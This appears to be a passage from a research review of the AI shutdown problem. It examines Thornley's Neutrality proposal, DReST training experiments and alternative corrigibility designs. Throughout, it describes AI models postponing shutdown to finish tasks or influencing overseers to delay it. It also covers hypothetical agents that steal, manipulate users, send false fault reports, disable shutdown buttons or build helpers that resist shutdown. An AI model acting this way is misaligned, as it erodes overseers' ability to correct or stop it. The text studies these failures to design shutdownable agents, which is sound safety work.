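Extra shutdown mechanisms don't help if the agent's work makes people less willing to use them, as useful work tends to do. Someone who is reluctant to press one button will be just as reluctant to press four. Thornley says that an agent that avoids early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting shutdown, while one that avoids it by satisfying the user is not. This distinction depends on what people want, which is one of his reasons for thinking that an aversion to resisting shutdown is hard to train. Neutrality is simpler because it doesn't use the distinction, so it can require the agent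 to manipulate the user or to satisfy them when doing so serves the agent's goal.

In a comment on *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader described an AI whose job is to make money for its user. The AI persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to people who run money-making AIs. The reader asked whether the AI is making money legitimately or bribing its user not to press the shutdown button.

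If the AI earned $200 a month and the stipend added $1,000, switching it off would cost the user $1,200 a month instead of $200. The user would then put up with much more before switching it off. Because the stipend would arrive only some time after the lobbying, lobbying is strictly speaking a mixed shift, and Neutrality doesn't settle whether the AI would do it. Neutrality+ would favour lobbying if the stipend was likely to arrive early enough in the AI's possible life.

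Another commenter suggested looking inside the AI to see whether it had considered the effect on the button, and whether it counted that effect as a pro, a con or neutral. The first reader replied that intentions are hard to judge even in people, giving the example of a revolutionary who may want only to overthrow an unjust hierarchy and still end up in power.

A neutral agent would always treat any change it made to the odds of the button being pressed as a neutral side effect, however strong a reason it had given its user to keep it running. Even a perfect reading of the AI's intentions could therefore show that it didn't want to stay on without showing that people would still be willing to turn it off.

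The critic who imagined the bombproof factories also said that an agent might manipulate people because doing so helps it make paperclips, without any thought of the button. Thornley answered that a neutral agent wouldn't use extra resources to be subtle, and that people can shut down an agent they notice manipulating them. The critic doubted that crude manipulation always takes fewer resources or works better. People who want control of a company tend to be subtle and patient, though usually not because they fear being killed.

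The critic is right about cases where subtlety works better. If a subtle sales pitch brings in ten orders and a crude one six, no matter how long the agent runs, Neutrality requires the subtle pitch. The agent chooses it to make sales, and people's failure to notice is a by-product.

Current models, which are not trained to be neutral, sometimes give the task as their reason for not stopping. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses, depending on the setting, put the task ahead of the request to stop. One model, Kimi K3, received a shutdown order because its budget was running out, and treated the order as a reason to finish its fix quickly. In another case, it confirmed that a request was genuine but postponed shutdown because it hadn't submitted its finished work. Many responses gave no reason or called the request suspicious, and a model's stated reason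 may not be what caused its behaviour. Still, a model could fail to stop because it is trying to finish a task, even if it attaches no value to staying on.

### Work or Steal

An agent can also gain from a choice that makes early shutdown more likely. In Thornley's case Work or Steal, an agent that earns money for its user can make $1 legally or steal $2 at timestep 1. If it steals, people will very probably shut it down at timestep 2. If it is still running after that, it earns another $100, whether it worked or stole.

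| Option | Total if shutdown comes at timestep 2 | Total if shutdown comes at timestep 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 (probability 0.01) | $101 (probability 0.99) |
| Steal | $2 (probability 0.99) | $102 (probability 0.01) |

Stealing is a dollar better at each length, so a neutral agent steals. Neutrality+ also favors stealing, by 104 to 102, and changing the weights can't reverse this because stealing is better at both lengths. But the user gets $100 on average if the agent works and only $3 if it steals.

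The agent would still steal if the later earnings were $1 million instead of $100. As in Thorstad's button game, the agent can lose an unlimited amount of performance by being neutral.

The threat of shutdown does not deter this neutral agent, which would steal if the theft brought in one cent more than honest work. A maximiser facing the same odds would steal only if the theft brought in more than $99, because it would probably lose its later earnings.

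A large enough fine could deter the agent from stealing. Suppose that whenever people shut it down at timestep 2 for stealing, they also fine its user. If the agent gave equal weight to the shorter and longer lives, any fine above $2 would make it work rather than steal. But to make the agent a sensible investor, its developers may have given the shorter life a weight of 0.01 and the longer one 0.99. The agent would then give a weight of only 0.01 to the fine, which its user would almost certainly have to pay, and 0.99 to the unlikely case in which it steals and nobody stops it. No fine under $100 would deter it.

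Thornley calls this behaviour reckless and accepts it as a downside of Neutrality. He points out that any approach short of full alignment will produce agents that sometimes do things people dislike. That is true, but this fault does not come from the agent's goal, since a maximiser with the same goal, a larger balance for the user, would have worked instead of stealing. Thornley has also argued that some recklessness is unavoidable, because an agent that avoided theft to protect its later earnings would have the same reason to disable its shutdown button.

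His more persuasive reply is that the downside is limited, because the agent steals but then lets people shut it down. The greater danger is an agent that does harm and can't be stopped. This reply works well for a theft of $2, but less well when the agent can do serious damage before anyone reacts, for example by deleting a hospital's records to save a dollar on storage.

Thornley adds that people can retrain the agent after shutting it down. In his example, they teach it to care about avoiding illegal actions as well as about the user's balance, which lowers the value of stealing at the first timestep from 2 to 0. Stealing then gives 0 at the shorter length and 100 at the longer one, while working gives 1 and 101, so the agent works.

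He sees this as a partial answer to the worry that alignment must succeed on the "first critical try" because a misaligned agent won't let developers try again. Under his proposal, developers have to get POST right on the first try but can correct the agent's other preferences later.

This is an advantage, but retraining has to do more for a neutral agent than for a maximiser. An aversion worth $2 would not stop a neutral agent from stealing $10. A maximiser with the same aversion would steal only for more than $101, because it would also risk losing its later earnings. Developers of a neutral agent can't rely on that deterrent, so they have to make the agent averse to everything they would shut it down for, and strongly enough to outweigh whatever it could gain. If they discover gaps in these aversions one at a time, from the agent's behaviour, the plan is safe only as long as each mistake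 causes tolerable harm.

### Building other agents

An agent that wants more paperclips may build other agents to help make them. Even if the original agent never resists shutdown, its helpers might. One reader asked Thornley whether he could stop a neutral agent from preferring to create helpers that resist shutdown, and also make it actively ensure that its helpers don't resist.

Thornley concedes that this is hard to guarantee. He points out that copies of a neutral agent are also neutral, and argues that people will find it easier to watch for and train against the production of non-neutral agents than every possible kind of resistance.

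The critic who gave the bombproof factories example doubted that neutral helpers would be the easy option, because ordinary maximisers are simpler to build. In the critic's example, an agent can set up a helper on an unsecured server in Singapore. A neutral helper takes 99,000 keystrokes to make, while a maximiser with a short time horizon takes only 55,000. If the maximiser is at least as productive, needing fewer keystrokes makes it the better choice at every length, so Neutrality requires the agent to build it.

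Thornley agreed that agents would have an advantage here if they accepted correction in a fuller sense. But he thought it better to start with agents that people can reliably shut down and work towards full alignment from there.

An agent might be able to download a helper instead of training one. Qwen 3.8 27B, the model that most often failed to stop in Biyani and colleagues' tests, has publicly available weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A downloaded helper would probably be less capable than the agent, but the agent wouldn't have to solve an alignment problem to get it.

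The choice of helper also depends on whether the agent cares about what happens after its own shutdown. The length of a trajectory is only the time until the first agent is shut down. Suppose people shut down that agent and then try to shut down its helper, but the helper resists and makes another 1,000 paperclips. If the first agent values those paperclips, a helper that resists is worth 1,000 more paperclips to it at every trajectory length, so it will reliably choose that helper over one that allows shutdown.

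Thornley therefore suggests training agents not to care about anything that happens after they shut down. Helpers that resist shutdown and helpers that allow it will mostly behave alike until people want to shut everything down, and by then the first agent expects to be off too. It would have little reason to prefer or avoid a helper that resists, so it would pick whichever took fewer keystrokes. Developers could add a preference for helpers that allow shutdown, and the agent would have little incentive to evade it, but that preference would still have to outweigh the 44,000 keystrokes the agent could save.

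### Paying to leave the odds alone

In the factory case, the agent lowers its chance of early shutdown from 90% to 1% to gain one paperclip. In the theft case, the agent raises that chance from 1% to 99% to gain one dollar. An agent that tried not to change its chance of shutdown would give up the paperclip and the dollar.

A neutral agent won't give up a paperclip to keep its chance of shutdown the same, so it won't build in the meadow. It doesn't treat either option as the default, and only compares the two at each length. Building in the meadow would leave it with one paperclip fewer at both lengths, in return only for different odds of shutdown from the other option. Neutrality forbids this for the same reason that it forbids giving up a paperclip to resist shutdown.

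People wouldn't want an agent that kept its chance of shutdown constant no matter what it had to give up. Good work makes people more likely to keep an agent running, so an agent trying to keep that chance constant might have to do its job worse, or deliberately cause trouble after each success. In a discussion of his theorems, Thornley agreed that agents shouldn't keep the probability of shutdown constant in all situations. He wants them to have no preference among their options when the probability of shutdown is the only thing they can influence. That condition doesn't hold if one factory site is even one paperclip better than the other, because the agent's choice then also affects how many paperclips it gets.

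## What trained agents do when they can change how long they run

Thornley and his coauthors train neutral agents with Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps running for the same length of time. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) tests DReST on simple agents that collect coins, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen and colleagues) later extends it to larger agents, including language models. In most of these experiments, the agent directly chooses how long it runs. Only the later tests on language models cover the situation deployed agents will face, where an agent's action merely changes its chance of shutdown.

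### How DReST works

Training proceeds in blocks. Within a block, the agent faces the same environment many times, 32 or 64 in these experiments, and each run ends at one of the lengths that the environment allows. The reward for a run is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

The second factor, c/m, is the agent's score divided by the best score possible at the length it chose. If the best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short life and 4 in a long one, taking either gives c/m = 1, so the agent earns no extra reward for the bigger coin. Taking a coin worth less than the best one at that length still lowers the reward.

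The first factor rewards the agent for varying its choice of length. N is the number of earlier runs in the block that had the same length as the current one, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1, so each repetition makes a length less rewarding. If the agent had spread its choices evenly over the k available lengths, each length would have come up (i − 1)/k times before run i. The factor is therefore above 1 for a length the agent has chosen less often than that, and below 1 for a length it has chosen more often.

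Suppose a block has two runs, there are two possible lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always takes the best coin. The agent earns 1 in the first run. In the second, it earns about 1.05 if the length differs from the first run's and about 0.95 if it is the same. The agent remembers nothing from earlier runs and can't tell from its observations which run it is in, so it can't deliberately alternate lengths and has to use the same probabilities every time. If it chooses the longer length with probability p, the two runs differ in length with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

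| Probability of choosing the long life | Probability that the two runs differ | Average reward for the block |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0% | 1.949 |
| 90% | 18% | 1.968 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.001 |

These differences are small, but they grow with the size of the block. Over 32 runs, an agent that always chose the same length would get a total reward of about 15.9, while one that chose evenly at random would average about 32.7. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any block of more than one run, a policy that maximises expected reward must choose evenly between the lengths and do as well as possible at each length.

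### Coins on a grid

The simple agents move one square at a time around a small grid that contains walls, coins of different values and a button that delays shutdown. In the main example from the 2025 experiments, a run lasts four timesteps, or eight if the agent steps on the button. The best coin the agent can get is worth 2 in a four-timestep run and 3 in an eight-timestep run. For comparison, Thornley and colleagues trained "default" agents, which were rewarded only for the value of the coins they collected. The DReST agents learned to choose the length of the run at random and to collect coins well at each length, and they didn't need many more runs than the default agents to become good collectors.

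Each of those agents learned only one grid, so the experiment couldn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to new ones. Cullen and colleagues therefore used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, and tested them on 200 others. None of the test layouts appeared in training, even rotated or mirrored.

Each agent gets two scores, usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the best possible result for its run length that the agent achieves on average. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's run lengths, calculated with the formula Thorstad sets out. With two possible lengths, it ranges from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one to 1 for one that chooses each equally often.

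| Agent | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that chose one length 21% of the time and the other 79% would score 0.75 for neutrality. This is well short of an even split, but the agent still has no preference between the lengths on Thornley's definition, and the argument for Neutrality requires only this lack of preference.

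The behaviour carried over to new grids much better when the training grids were more varied. After a shorter training run, PPO agents given only 34 grids scored 0.52 for neutrality on new ones, while those given all 976 scored 0.81.

More surprisingly, the DReST agents were also more useful than the default agents on new grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random keeps an agent from memorising its training grids. With PPO, the default agents scored higher on the training grids, 0.947 against 0.886, but their scores fell more on new grids.

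### What random choice gives up

The usefulness score compares each run with the best possible run of the same length. It doesn't count what an agent loses by choosing a shorter run, so the DReST agents' higher scores don't mean that they collected more coins. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. A default agent that always pressed the button would collect 4, and an agent equally likely to choose either option would collect 3 on average, but both would have perfect usefulness. Both would still have it if the further coin were worth 1,000 and the averages were 1,000 and 501.

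This is the unlimited loss that Thorstad objects to in his button game. Cullen and colleagues concede that the average number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They don't use it because an agent could maximise it only by preferring to run longer, and such an agent might resist shutdown.

An agent that chooses evenly at random between two run lengths, and does its best at each, collects at least half the coins the default agent could. With ten lengths, it collects at least a tenth, though there is no limit on the number of coins it can lose in either case.

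Thornley and colleagues would add that random choice belongs to training, where the agent can pick a length with certainty. A deployed agent chooses between lotteries and, if the theory is right, follows Neutrality instead of choosing at random. This answers the complaint that a deployed agent would waste half of its opportunities, but it can make the loss worse. If pressing the button took effort worth one coin and raised the chance of the long life from 1% to 99%, a neutral agent would never press it and would average about 12 coins, while an agent that always pressed it would average about 989.

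This matters less when someone else can keep the agent running. A user who wants the 1,000 coins can usually leave it on. The loss is serious when only the agent can prevent a shutdown that nobody wants, for instance when a server is about to fail overnight.

### Paying for better odds

For language models, Cullen and colleagues replaced the grids with written tasks. In one, the model analyses a dataset for an economist. The model can shut down after 50,000 timesteps and deliver an analysis that scores 5 or 3, or shut down after 100,000 and deliver one that scores 9 or 7. DReST trains it to choose at random between the analyses that score 5 and 9, and to avoid the other two.

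In October 2026, new experiments replaced the earlier results for language models, which had been partly driven by the order of the options. The new experiments vary that order and use four models (Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b). On kinds of task that did not appear in training, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality. Those scores are fairly close to the average of about 0.90 that a perfectly even chooser would get, since neutrality is estimated from only eight answers per prompt. The same models trained with a default reward scored at most 0.06. All of the models scored at least 0.99 for usefulness.

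The next test checks whether a model that has learned to choose at random between guaranteed outcomes will also refuse to give up score for better odds. As in the speechwriting case, each prompt offers an option that makes late shutdown more likely and raises the expected score, but lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late.

Cullen and colleagues gave each model 500 such prompts, then added 300 in which paying raises the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

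| Model | Pays, main test: default training | Pays, main test: DReST | Pays, small gain: default training | Pays, small gain: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

In every case, DReST lowered the share of answers in which the models chose to pay to change their chance of shutdown, even though their training included no choices with uncertain outcomes. Cullen and colleagues take this as support for Thornley's prediction that training for POST makes agents more likely to satisfy Neutrality.

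The results are in the right direction, but the models are still far from Neutrality, which would make every figure zero. In the main test, all four models paid in about two thirds or more of their answers. They had learned to choose randomly between lengths but had not learned the costly-shifts principle.

The DReST models also paid less often when the gain was small. This makes sense for a model that acts to raise its expected score, but the size of the gain should make no difference to a neutral one. This pattern suggests that DReST weakened the models' tendency to maximise their expected score without replacing it.

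One alternative explanation is that DReST just makes a model's answers noisier. Noise would pull a rate of 87% towards 50%, and every change in the main test is in that direction. Cullen and colleagues reply that noise could not push a rate below 50%, yet the rate fell below 50% for Qwen3-14B on the small gains and, barely, for Granite. They also found that the DReST models still gave the expected answer nearly every time when the choice was easy. When they directly raised the randomness of the untrained Qwen model, its rates changed by only about two percentage points before many of its answers became unreadable. These results make noise alone an unlikely explanation, although the clearest of them comes from one model on a test that the researchers added after noticing that small gains produced the largest effects.

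The same worry is harder to dismiss for a test in the first version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (April 2026), in which a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, could influence a human overseer to delay its shutdown. In one prompt, doing this made late shutdown much more likely but reduced the coins the model would collect, from 21 to 8 if shutdown came early and from 46 to 30 if it came late. The default model influenced the overseer in 91% of cases and the DReST model in 47%. The drop is large, but 47% is also close to the 50% expected from random choice, and DReST had just trained the model to choose at random.

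### A perfect score for interfering

Entropy is a bad target when people have already set the odds of each length, as in the choice between Allow and Free Resist. If they have set an agent to shut down at the short length 99% of the time, the agent must lower that to 50% to get a perfect score, which makes the long length fifty times as likely as they intended.

Cullen and colleagues avoid this mistake in their tests with uncertain outcomes, where they count how often a model changes the odds instead of using the entropy score. But they mention training agents directly on a weighted sum of usefulness and neutrality as a possible alternative to DReST. In an environment where the agent can influence only the odds, this would train the agent to interfere with them.

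DReST itself would also reward an agent for shifting the odds of shutdown if the agent could. For example, in a block of 32 runs with λ at 0.9, shutdown might come at the short length 99% of the time unless the agent intervened. An agent that left the odds alone and did its best at each length would average a reward of about 16.7 for the block, while one that evened out the odds for free would average about 32.7. Even if intervening lowered its score by a fifth at each length, the agent would still average about 26.2. DReST would then be rewarding the agent for giving up some of its score to shift the odds, which Neutrality forbids.

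This is a strong reason to use DReST only in environments where the agent's choice determines the length of the run with certainty, which is where Cullen and colleagues recommend using it. That restriction may be difficult to keep for agents meant for messier work. An agent that browses the web or waits for people to answer its messages often can't know how long a run will last, so its trainers would have to make sure that chance didn't affect the lengths DReST counts.

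### The shifts that the tests cover

The grid experiments don't involve any of the four kinds of shift, because pressing the button always changes how long the agent runs. The tests on language models cover three of the four. Besides the prompts about paying for later shutdown, Cullen and colleagues ran five control tests of 200 prompts each.

| Kind of shift | What changing the odds does | How often the DReST models change them |
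|---|---|---|
| Costly | Delays shutdown and raises the expected score | 45% to 93% |
| Costly | Lowers the expected score as well | 3% to 8% |
| Costly | Brings shutdown forward | 0.1% to 2.4% |
| Profitable | Improves the score at one length or both | 95% to 100% |
| Profitable | Brings shutdown forward and improves the scores | 92% to 98% |
| Free | Leaves the score at each length unchanged | Not in the main results |
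| Mixed | Improves one score and worsens the other | No test |

Only the first row distinguishes a neutral model from a maximiser. In the other rows with figures, the default models gave nearly the same answers as the DReST models. The shifts in the first row that lower the score do so at both lengths, so they don't show what a model would do if a shift lowered the score at only one.

The high rates for profitable shifts are what Neutrality requires, as in the case of the factory on the shutdown button.

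Neutrality doesn't require an agent to accept or refuse a free change in its chance of shutdown. An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that two smaller models responded differently to DReST training. Qwen3-8B became close to indifferent, while Llama-3.1-8B became reluctant to change the odds, even when doing so would have improved its score. These results are weak evidence because they predate the correction for the order of the options. If the Qwen result held up, it would match the theory in which the agent chooses at random, and the model would take a free chance to avoid shutdown about half the time.

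A single question about a free change to an agent's chance of shutdown can't show whether the agent leaves that chance alone throughout its work. To test that, researchers would have to set the chance of early shutdown in advance, say at 99%, and give the agent a long task with many free opportunities to raise or lower it. They would then measure how far the final chance was from 99%. A larger difference in either direction would be a worse result, even if the agent had chosen at random.

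Some of the opportunities should also be hard to recognise. The existing prompts list each action as a separate option with its exact effect on the odds, but a model writing to its user isn't told when one wording would make the user less willing to switch it off. Running the same task with default models would show whether DReST makes this kind of interference rarer or replaces a consistent push towards later shutdown with a random one.

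## What an agent would need in order to avoid free shifts

Random interference with shutdown is better than a steady push towards staying on, but people who want to decide when an agent stops would rather it did not change the odds at all. One apparent fix is to give the agent another preference. If it preferred a 90% chance of early shutdown to a 10% chance whenever its options had the same utility at every length, it would reliably choose Allow over Free Resist.

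But suppose people want the agent to keep running and have set the chance of early shutdown at 10%. The agent could raise it to 90% for free, perhaps by reporting a fault that doesn't exist. The two lotteries are the same as before, so the same preference would make the agent send the false report.

An agent with a fixed ranking of the odds of shutdown will move them towards its favourite whenever doing so is free. If it prefers a higher chance of shutdown, it will sometimes seek shutdown, and reversing the preference would make it sometimes resist shutdown instead. To leave the odds alone, the agent has to choose whichever lottery is the default, even when the same two lotteries are on offer and only the default has changed. The lotteries themselves don't show which one is the default, so the agent also needs that information.

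### One pair of lotteries, two defaults

In 2024, Thornley compared two choices, Work or Steal and Disable or Focus, for an agent that earns money for its user. In Disable or Focus, the agent knows that people dislike what it is doing and will almost certainly shut it down at timestep 2. It can focus on earning money or spend some of its resources on disabling its shutdown button. Disabling the button lowers its earnings at the first timestep from $2 to $1, but makes it likely to run until timestep 100, earning $1 at each later timestep.

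| Work or Steal | Disable or Focus | Total if shutdown comes at timestep 2 | Total if shutdown comes at timestep 100 | Early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Disable | $1 | $99 | Unlikely |
| Steal | Focus | $2 | $100 | Very likely |

People want the agent to pick Work in the first choice and Focus in the second. If its preferences depend only on when shutdown comes and how much it earns at each timestep, it can't do both, because Work is the same lottery as Disable and Steal is the same lottery as Focus. This is why Thornley thinks some recklessness is unavoidable.

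Focusing leaves the chance of shutdown where people set it, whereas stealing raises it. If we remove the extra dollar, so that all four options earn the same at each length, both changes to the odds become free shifts, and Neutrality doesn't determine either choice. A preference for later shutdown would stop the agent from stealing but make it disable the button, and a preference for earlier shutdown would do the reverse.

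Thornley's remedy for theft, retraining the agent to dislike it, gets around this. The agent would still focus rather than disable, since neither involves stealing. His definitions allow such a dislike because they treat a trajectory as a sequence of states and actions, most of which a list of dollars or paperclips leaves out.

An agent could also care about honouring shutdown requests, as Thorstad suggests. Requests are a convenient way to set the default because people can make or withdraw them at any time. But if the ending of the persuasive sentence makes the user less inclined to ask for a shutdown, there may never be a request to honour. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem requires that agents not try to prevent requests, but an agent that picks between two endings at random isn't trying to prevent them.

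### Keeping the default

In some theories of choice, an agent that lacks a preference sticks with the status quo, which the economist Truman Bewley called inertia. Thornley cites Bewley, the economists Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok, and the AI safety researcher John Wentworth for this view.

An agent with inertia chooses Allow over Free Resist because Allow is the default. If people set the chance of early shutdown at 10%, the agent leaves that chance unchanged too.

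Inertia can also settle mixed shifts, which Neutrality leaves open. In Evidence of Power, for example, an agent that followed Neutrality and otherwise kept the default would allow shutdown, even though Neutrality+ favours resisting by 10 to 4. But in Exploit or Invest, where each option is better at one length, the same agent would never invest if exploiting were the default, whatever the return. Developers could apply inertia only to options that change the odds of shutdown and use Neutrality+ for the rest, but much of what a capable agent does will change those odds a little.

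Inertia cannot prevent profitable shifts, because it applies only where the agent has no preference. The agent prefers the factory site on top of its shutdown button because that site yields an extra paperclip.

Looking ahead can also give an agent a reason to make a free shift. Suppose it could move for free to another server, where early shutdown is less likely and agents will later get a faster processor. If it considers one step at a time, it stays where it is and misses the processor. If it compares whole plans, it prefers to move. Thornley has raised the problem of missed benefits against Wentworth's rule, since an agent that refuses every trade it doesn't prefer can end up with something worse than it could have had. For shutdown, the preference for moving is more worrying, because an agent that plans better leaves fewer choices to inertia.

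Thornley objects that some choices have no obvious default. The persuasive sentence is a good example, because the user doesn't already have either ending. Developers could choose a default, such as the ending an older model would have written, but that ending might be the one that makes the user reluctant to press the button. Stopping mid-sentence would also affect the chance of shutdown, because it gives the user a new reason to switch the model off.

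In other cases the status quo is obvious but bad. Suppose an agent discovers a fault in itself that would lead its user to shut it down. If saying nothing is the default, an agent with inertia will keep quiet. Thorstad drops the usual requirement that agents never try to cause their own shutdown, because he doesn't assume it would be bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Or suppose a software update accidentally disconnects the off-switch, and the agent could reconnect it without effort. If the default is the current state of things, the agent will leave the switch disconnected. People would have to choose the default for such cases, and they may not know that one has arisen.

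### Breaking ties

A narrower rule would use the default only to break ties. In a comment, Thornley distinguished the rule that narrows down an agent's options from the rule that picks among those left, and gave keeping an option already in hand as one possible tie-breaker. The agent could follow Neutrality+ and use the default as its tie-breaker. It would choose the option with odds closer to the default when two options have the same utility at every length. It would then allow shutdown rather than take Free Resist, and would still invest when it should.

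This works only for exact ties. If resisting added a thousandth of a paperclip at one length, the agent would resist. Developers might therefore want it to ignore small differences. It could treat any difference of less than one paperclip as a tie and then choose the option closer to the default odds, but that would create a new problem.

| Option | Paperclips at each length | Chance of early shutdown |
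|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 90% |
| Small shift | 10.6 | 50% |
| Large shift | 11.2 | 10% |

The agent chooses the default over the small shift, and the small shift over the large one, because a difference of 0.6 paperclips counts as a tie. But it chooses the large shift over the default, because a difference of 1.2 is too large to count as a tie. Its preferences are therefore cyclic, which violates an assumption of Thornley's argument for Neutrality. If all three options are available, Maximality rules out all of them.

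*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) builds a different tie-breaker into the agent's goal. Each time the agent acts, it also decides whether to accept any update that arrives through an official channel, including a shutdown. It can refuse without penalty. Either way, it is rewarded with what it would expect to achieve under its original goal if it refused. If it accepts, it also gets a small bonus.

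In Hudson's example, a robot must cross a tile on the way to its target, where it may receive a shutdown request. A button off the direct route disables the requests. The robot detours to press the button if developers forbid it to refuse requests, and it tries to set off requests if they reward it for shutting down. To see how the bonus helps, suppose the direct route is worth 10 when the robot refuses updates, the detour is worth 9, and the bonus is 0.1.

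| Route | Refuse updates | Accept updates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 10.1 |
| Detour to the button | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot takes the direct route and accepts updates. A tiny bonus is enough, because refusing and accepting would otherwise be worth the same. But the bonus doesn't make the direct route worth more than the detour. If the detour took no extra time, accepting updates would be worth 10.1 on either route, so the robot might take the detour, press the button, and never receive the request it was ready to accept.

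Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the agent has no strict reason to avoid preventing updates if doing so leaves it no worse off, so people must ensure that disrupting the update system leaves it at least slightly worse off. Hudson's design doesn't involve preferences about how long the agent runs, so the problem isn't limited to POST.

### A small dislike of resisting

Developers can avoid the tie by training the agent to dislike resisting shutdown. Let d be the size of this dislike, measured in paperclips and subtracted at every length. Free Resist is then worth 1 − d in a short life and 3 − d in a long one, while Allow is still worth 1 and 3. Free Resist is now worse than Allow at each length, so Neutrality rules it out however small d is. A maximiser would need a dislike of more than 1.6 paperclips to choose Allow, because Free Resist adds 1.6 to its expected total.

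A dislike also stops the agent from resisting for gains smaller than d. The table compares a dislike of half a paperclip with the exact tie-breaker. The last column weights the two lengths equally.

| Gain from resisting in a short life | Gain in a long life | Neutrality+ with tie-breaker | Neutrality, d = 0.5 | Neutrality+, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Resists | Allows | Allows |
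| 0 | 0.8 | Resists | Either | Allows |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Resists | Either | Resists |
| 1 | 1 | Resists | Resists | Resists |

Under Neutrality+, the agent resists if its two gains add up to more than 2d. Hudson criticises Thornley's approach for treating a very small probability of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. This makes the dislike easier to outweigh. In the fourth row, for example, the gain of 0.8 counts in full even if the agent has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving long enough to get it.

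The dislike can be useful even if it covers only some ways of resisting. Hudson points out that people can't list every way an agent might block a shutdown signal, because there are too many and the agent may notice some that people missed. Unlike a maximiser, a neutral agent won't search for the ways people missed, although it may still use one by chance.

Suppose an agent has 20 free chances to cut the current probability of early shutdown by a tenth. It recognises 15 as resistance and refuses them, but takes each of the other five half the time. If people began with a 90% chance of shutting it down, they would keep about a 70% chance on average. They would keep about 32% if the agent recognised none of the 20 as resistance. A maximiser that disliked resistance but failed to recognise the same five chances would take all five, leaving people with about 53%.

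Thornley gives a similar example about repairs. Developers train an agent to fix its shutdown button, which requires connecting ten wires, but the agent's urge to fix it is fully satisfied after nine. A maximiser has a strong reason to stop at nine, because the button won't work with only nine wires connected. A neutral agent doesn't care whether the button works, so Thornley expects its training to carry over better. He assumes that the real and fake repairs take the same resources. But connecting nine wires would normally take less effort than connecting ten, so a neutral agent might also stop at nine.

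### What counts as resisting

Thornley hopes that developers will train agents to dislike resisting shutdown, but he doesn't want to rely on that training. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, or the agent may learn the wrong thing even when the rewards are right. Developers also have no dependable way to check what the agent has learned, and it may begin to work against them during training. He thinks all four problems are worse for complex requirements, and "don't resist shutdown" is complex because whether an agent is manipulating its user or satisfying them depends on what people want.

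Thorstad thinks this worry assumes too much. He thinks developers would have to train this particular dislike only if the agent was already disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore people who asked it to stop. That is a fair reply to an argument that catastrophe is likely, but it is less relevant to free shifts. An agent could respect every request it received and still work in a way that made some requests less likely.

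A weak dislike avoids part of Thornley's difficulty. It doesn't need to outweigh everything the agent might gain by staying on, so developers don't have to get its strength right. But it still has to apply to the right actions. If the agent copies itself to another server, that is easy to recognise as resistance, but it also uses resources, so a neutral agent would usually avoid it anyway. Free shifts are more likely to come from how the agent words an answer or arranges its ordinary work. Those are the hardest to tell apart from good service, so the dislike is least reliable for the shifts that Neutrality doesn't prevent.

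The agent doesn't have to be certain that an ending is manipulative. If it thinks one ending has a 1% chance of being manipulative and the other has none, the first loses 0.01d at each length, which is enough to decide an exact tie. But the agent needs some idea of which ending is more manipulative. If it has learned a cruder dislike of anything that makes people keep it running, it will choose the ending that pleases the user less. At each length, it will give up no more than d to do this, so a weak dislike does limited damage when training gets it wrong. A stronger dislike would prevent more profitable shifts but do more harm if it applied to the wrong actions.

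### Costs that people impose

People could instead impose a penalty themselves, for example by pledging, as Thornley suggests, not to trade with agents that resist shutdown. They would decide what the default is and could change it without retraining the agent, but they would also have to recognise interference when it happens.

Even weak enforcement can be enough to prevent a free shift. Suppose people take one paperclip from an agent when they catch it resisting, and they catch it 1% of the time. Choosing Free Resist then loses the agent an average of a hundredth of a paperclip, so a neutral agent allows shutdown. If people shut down every agent they catch, an agent that lives longer knows it has escaped and loses nothing. Neutrality still leads the agent to allow shutdown, because resisting leaves it worse off in a short life.

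False accusations can undo this. If people wrongly penalise 2% of the agents that allow shutdown, they have to catch more than 2% of those that resist before resisting makes a penalty more likely. Using the persuasive sentence could easily make a penalty less likely, because a user persuaded by it is unlikely to complain, while a user who gets a blunter answer might.

The agent also has to bear the cost before it shuts down. If developers follow Thornley's suggestion and train the agent not to care about what happens after shutdown, it will ignore a threat to destroy its paperclips the day after. Imposing the cost in advance avoids this and fits Hudson's advice to make disruption costly. For example, developers could require slow approval for any change to the shutdown system, though they can't do that for every choice of words.

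### Penalties for leaving a baseline

Impact measures are another way to discourage unwanted changes. They penalise an agent for its effects on the world, compared with a baseline that represents what would have happened otherwise. For shutdown, the penalty could depend on how far the agent moves the odds. If p is the chance of early shutdown under an option and p₀ is the chance under the baseline, the agent loses

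k × |p − p₀|

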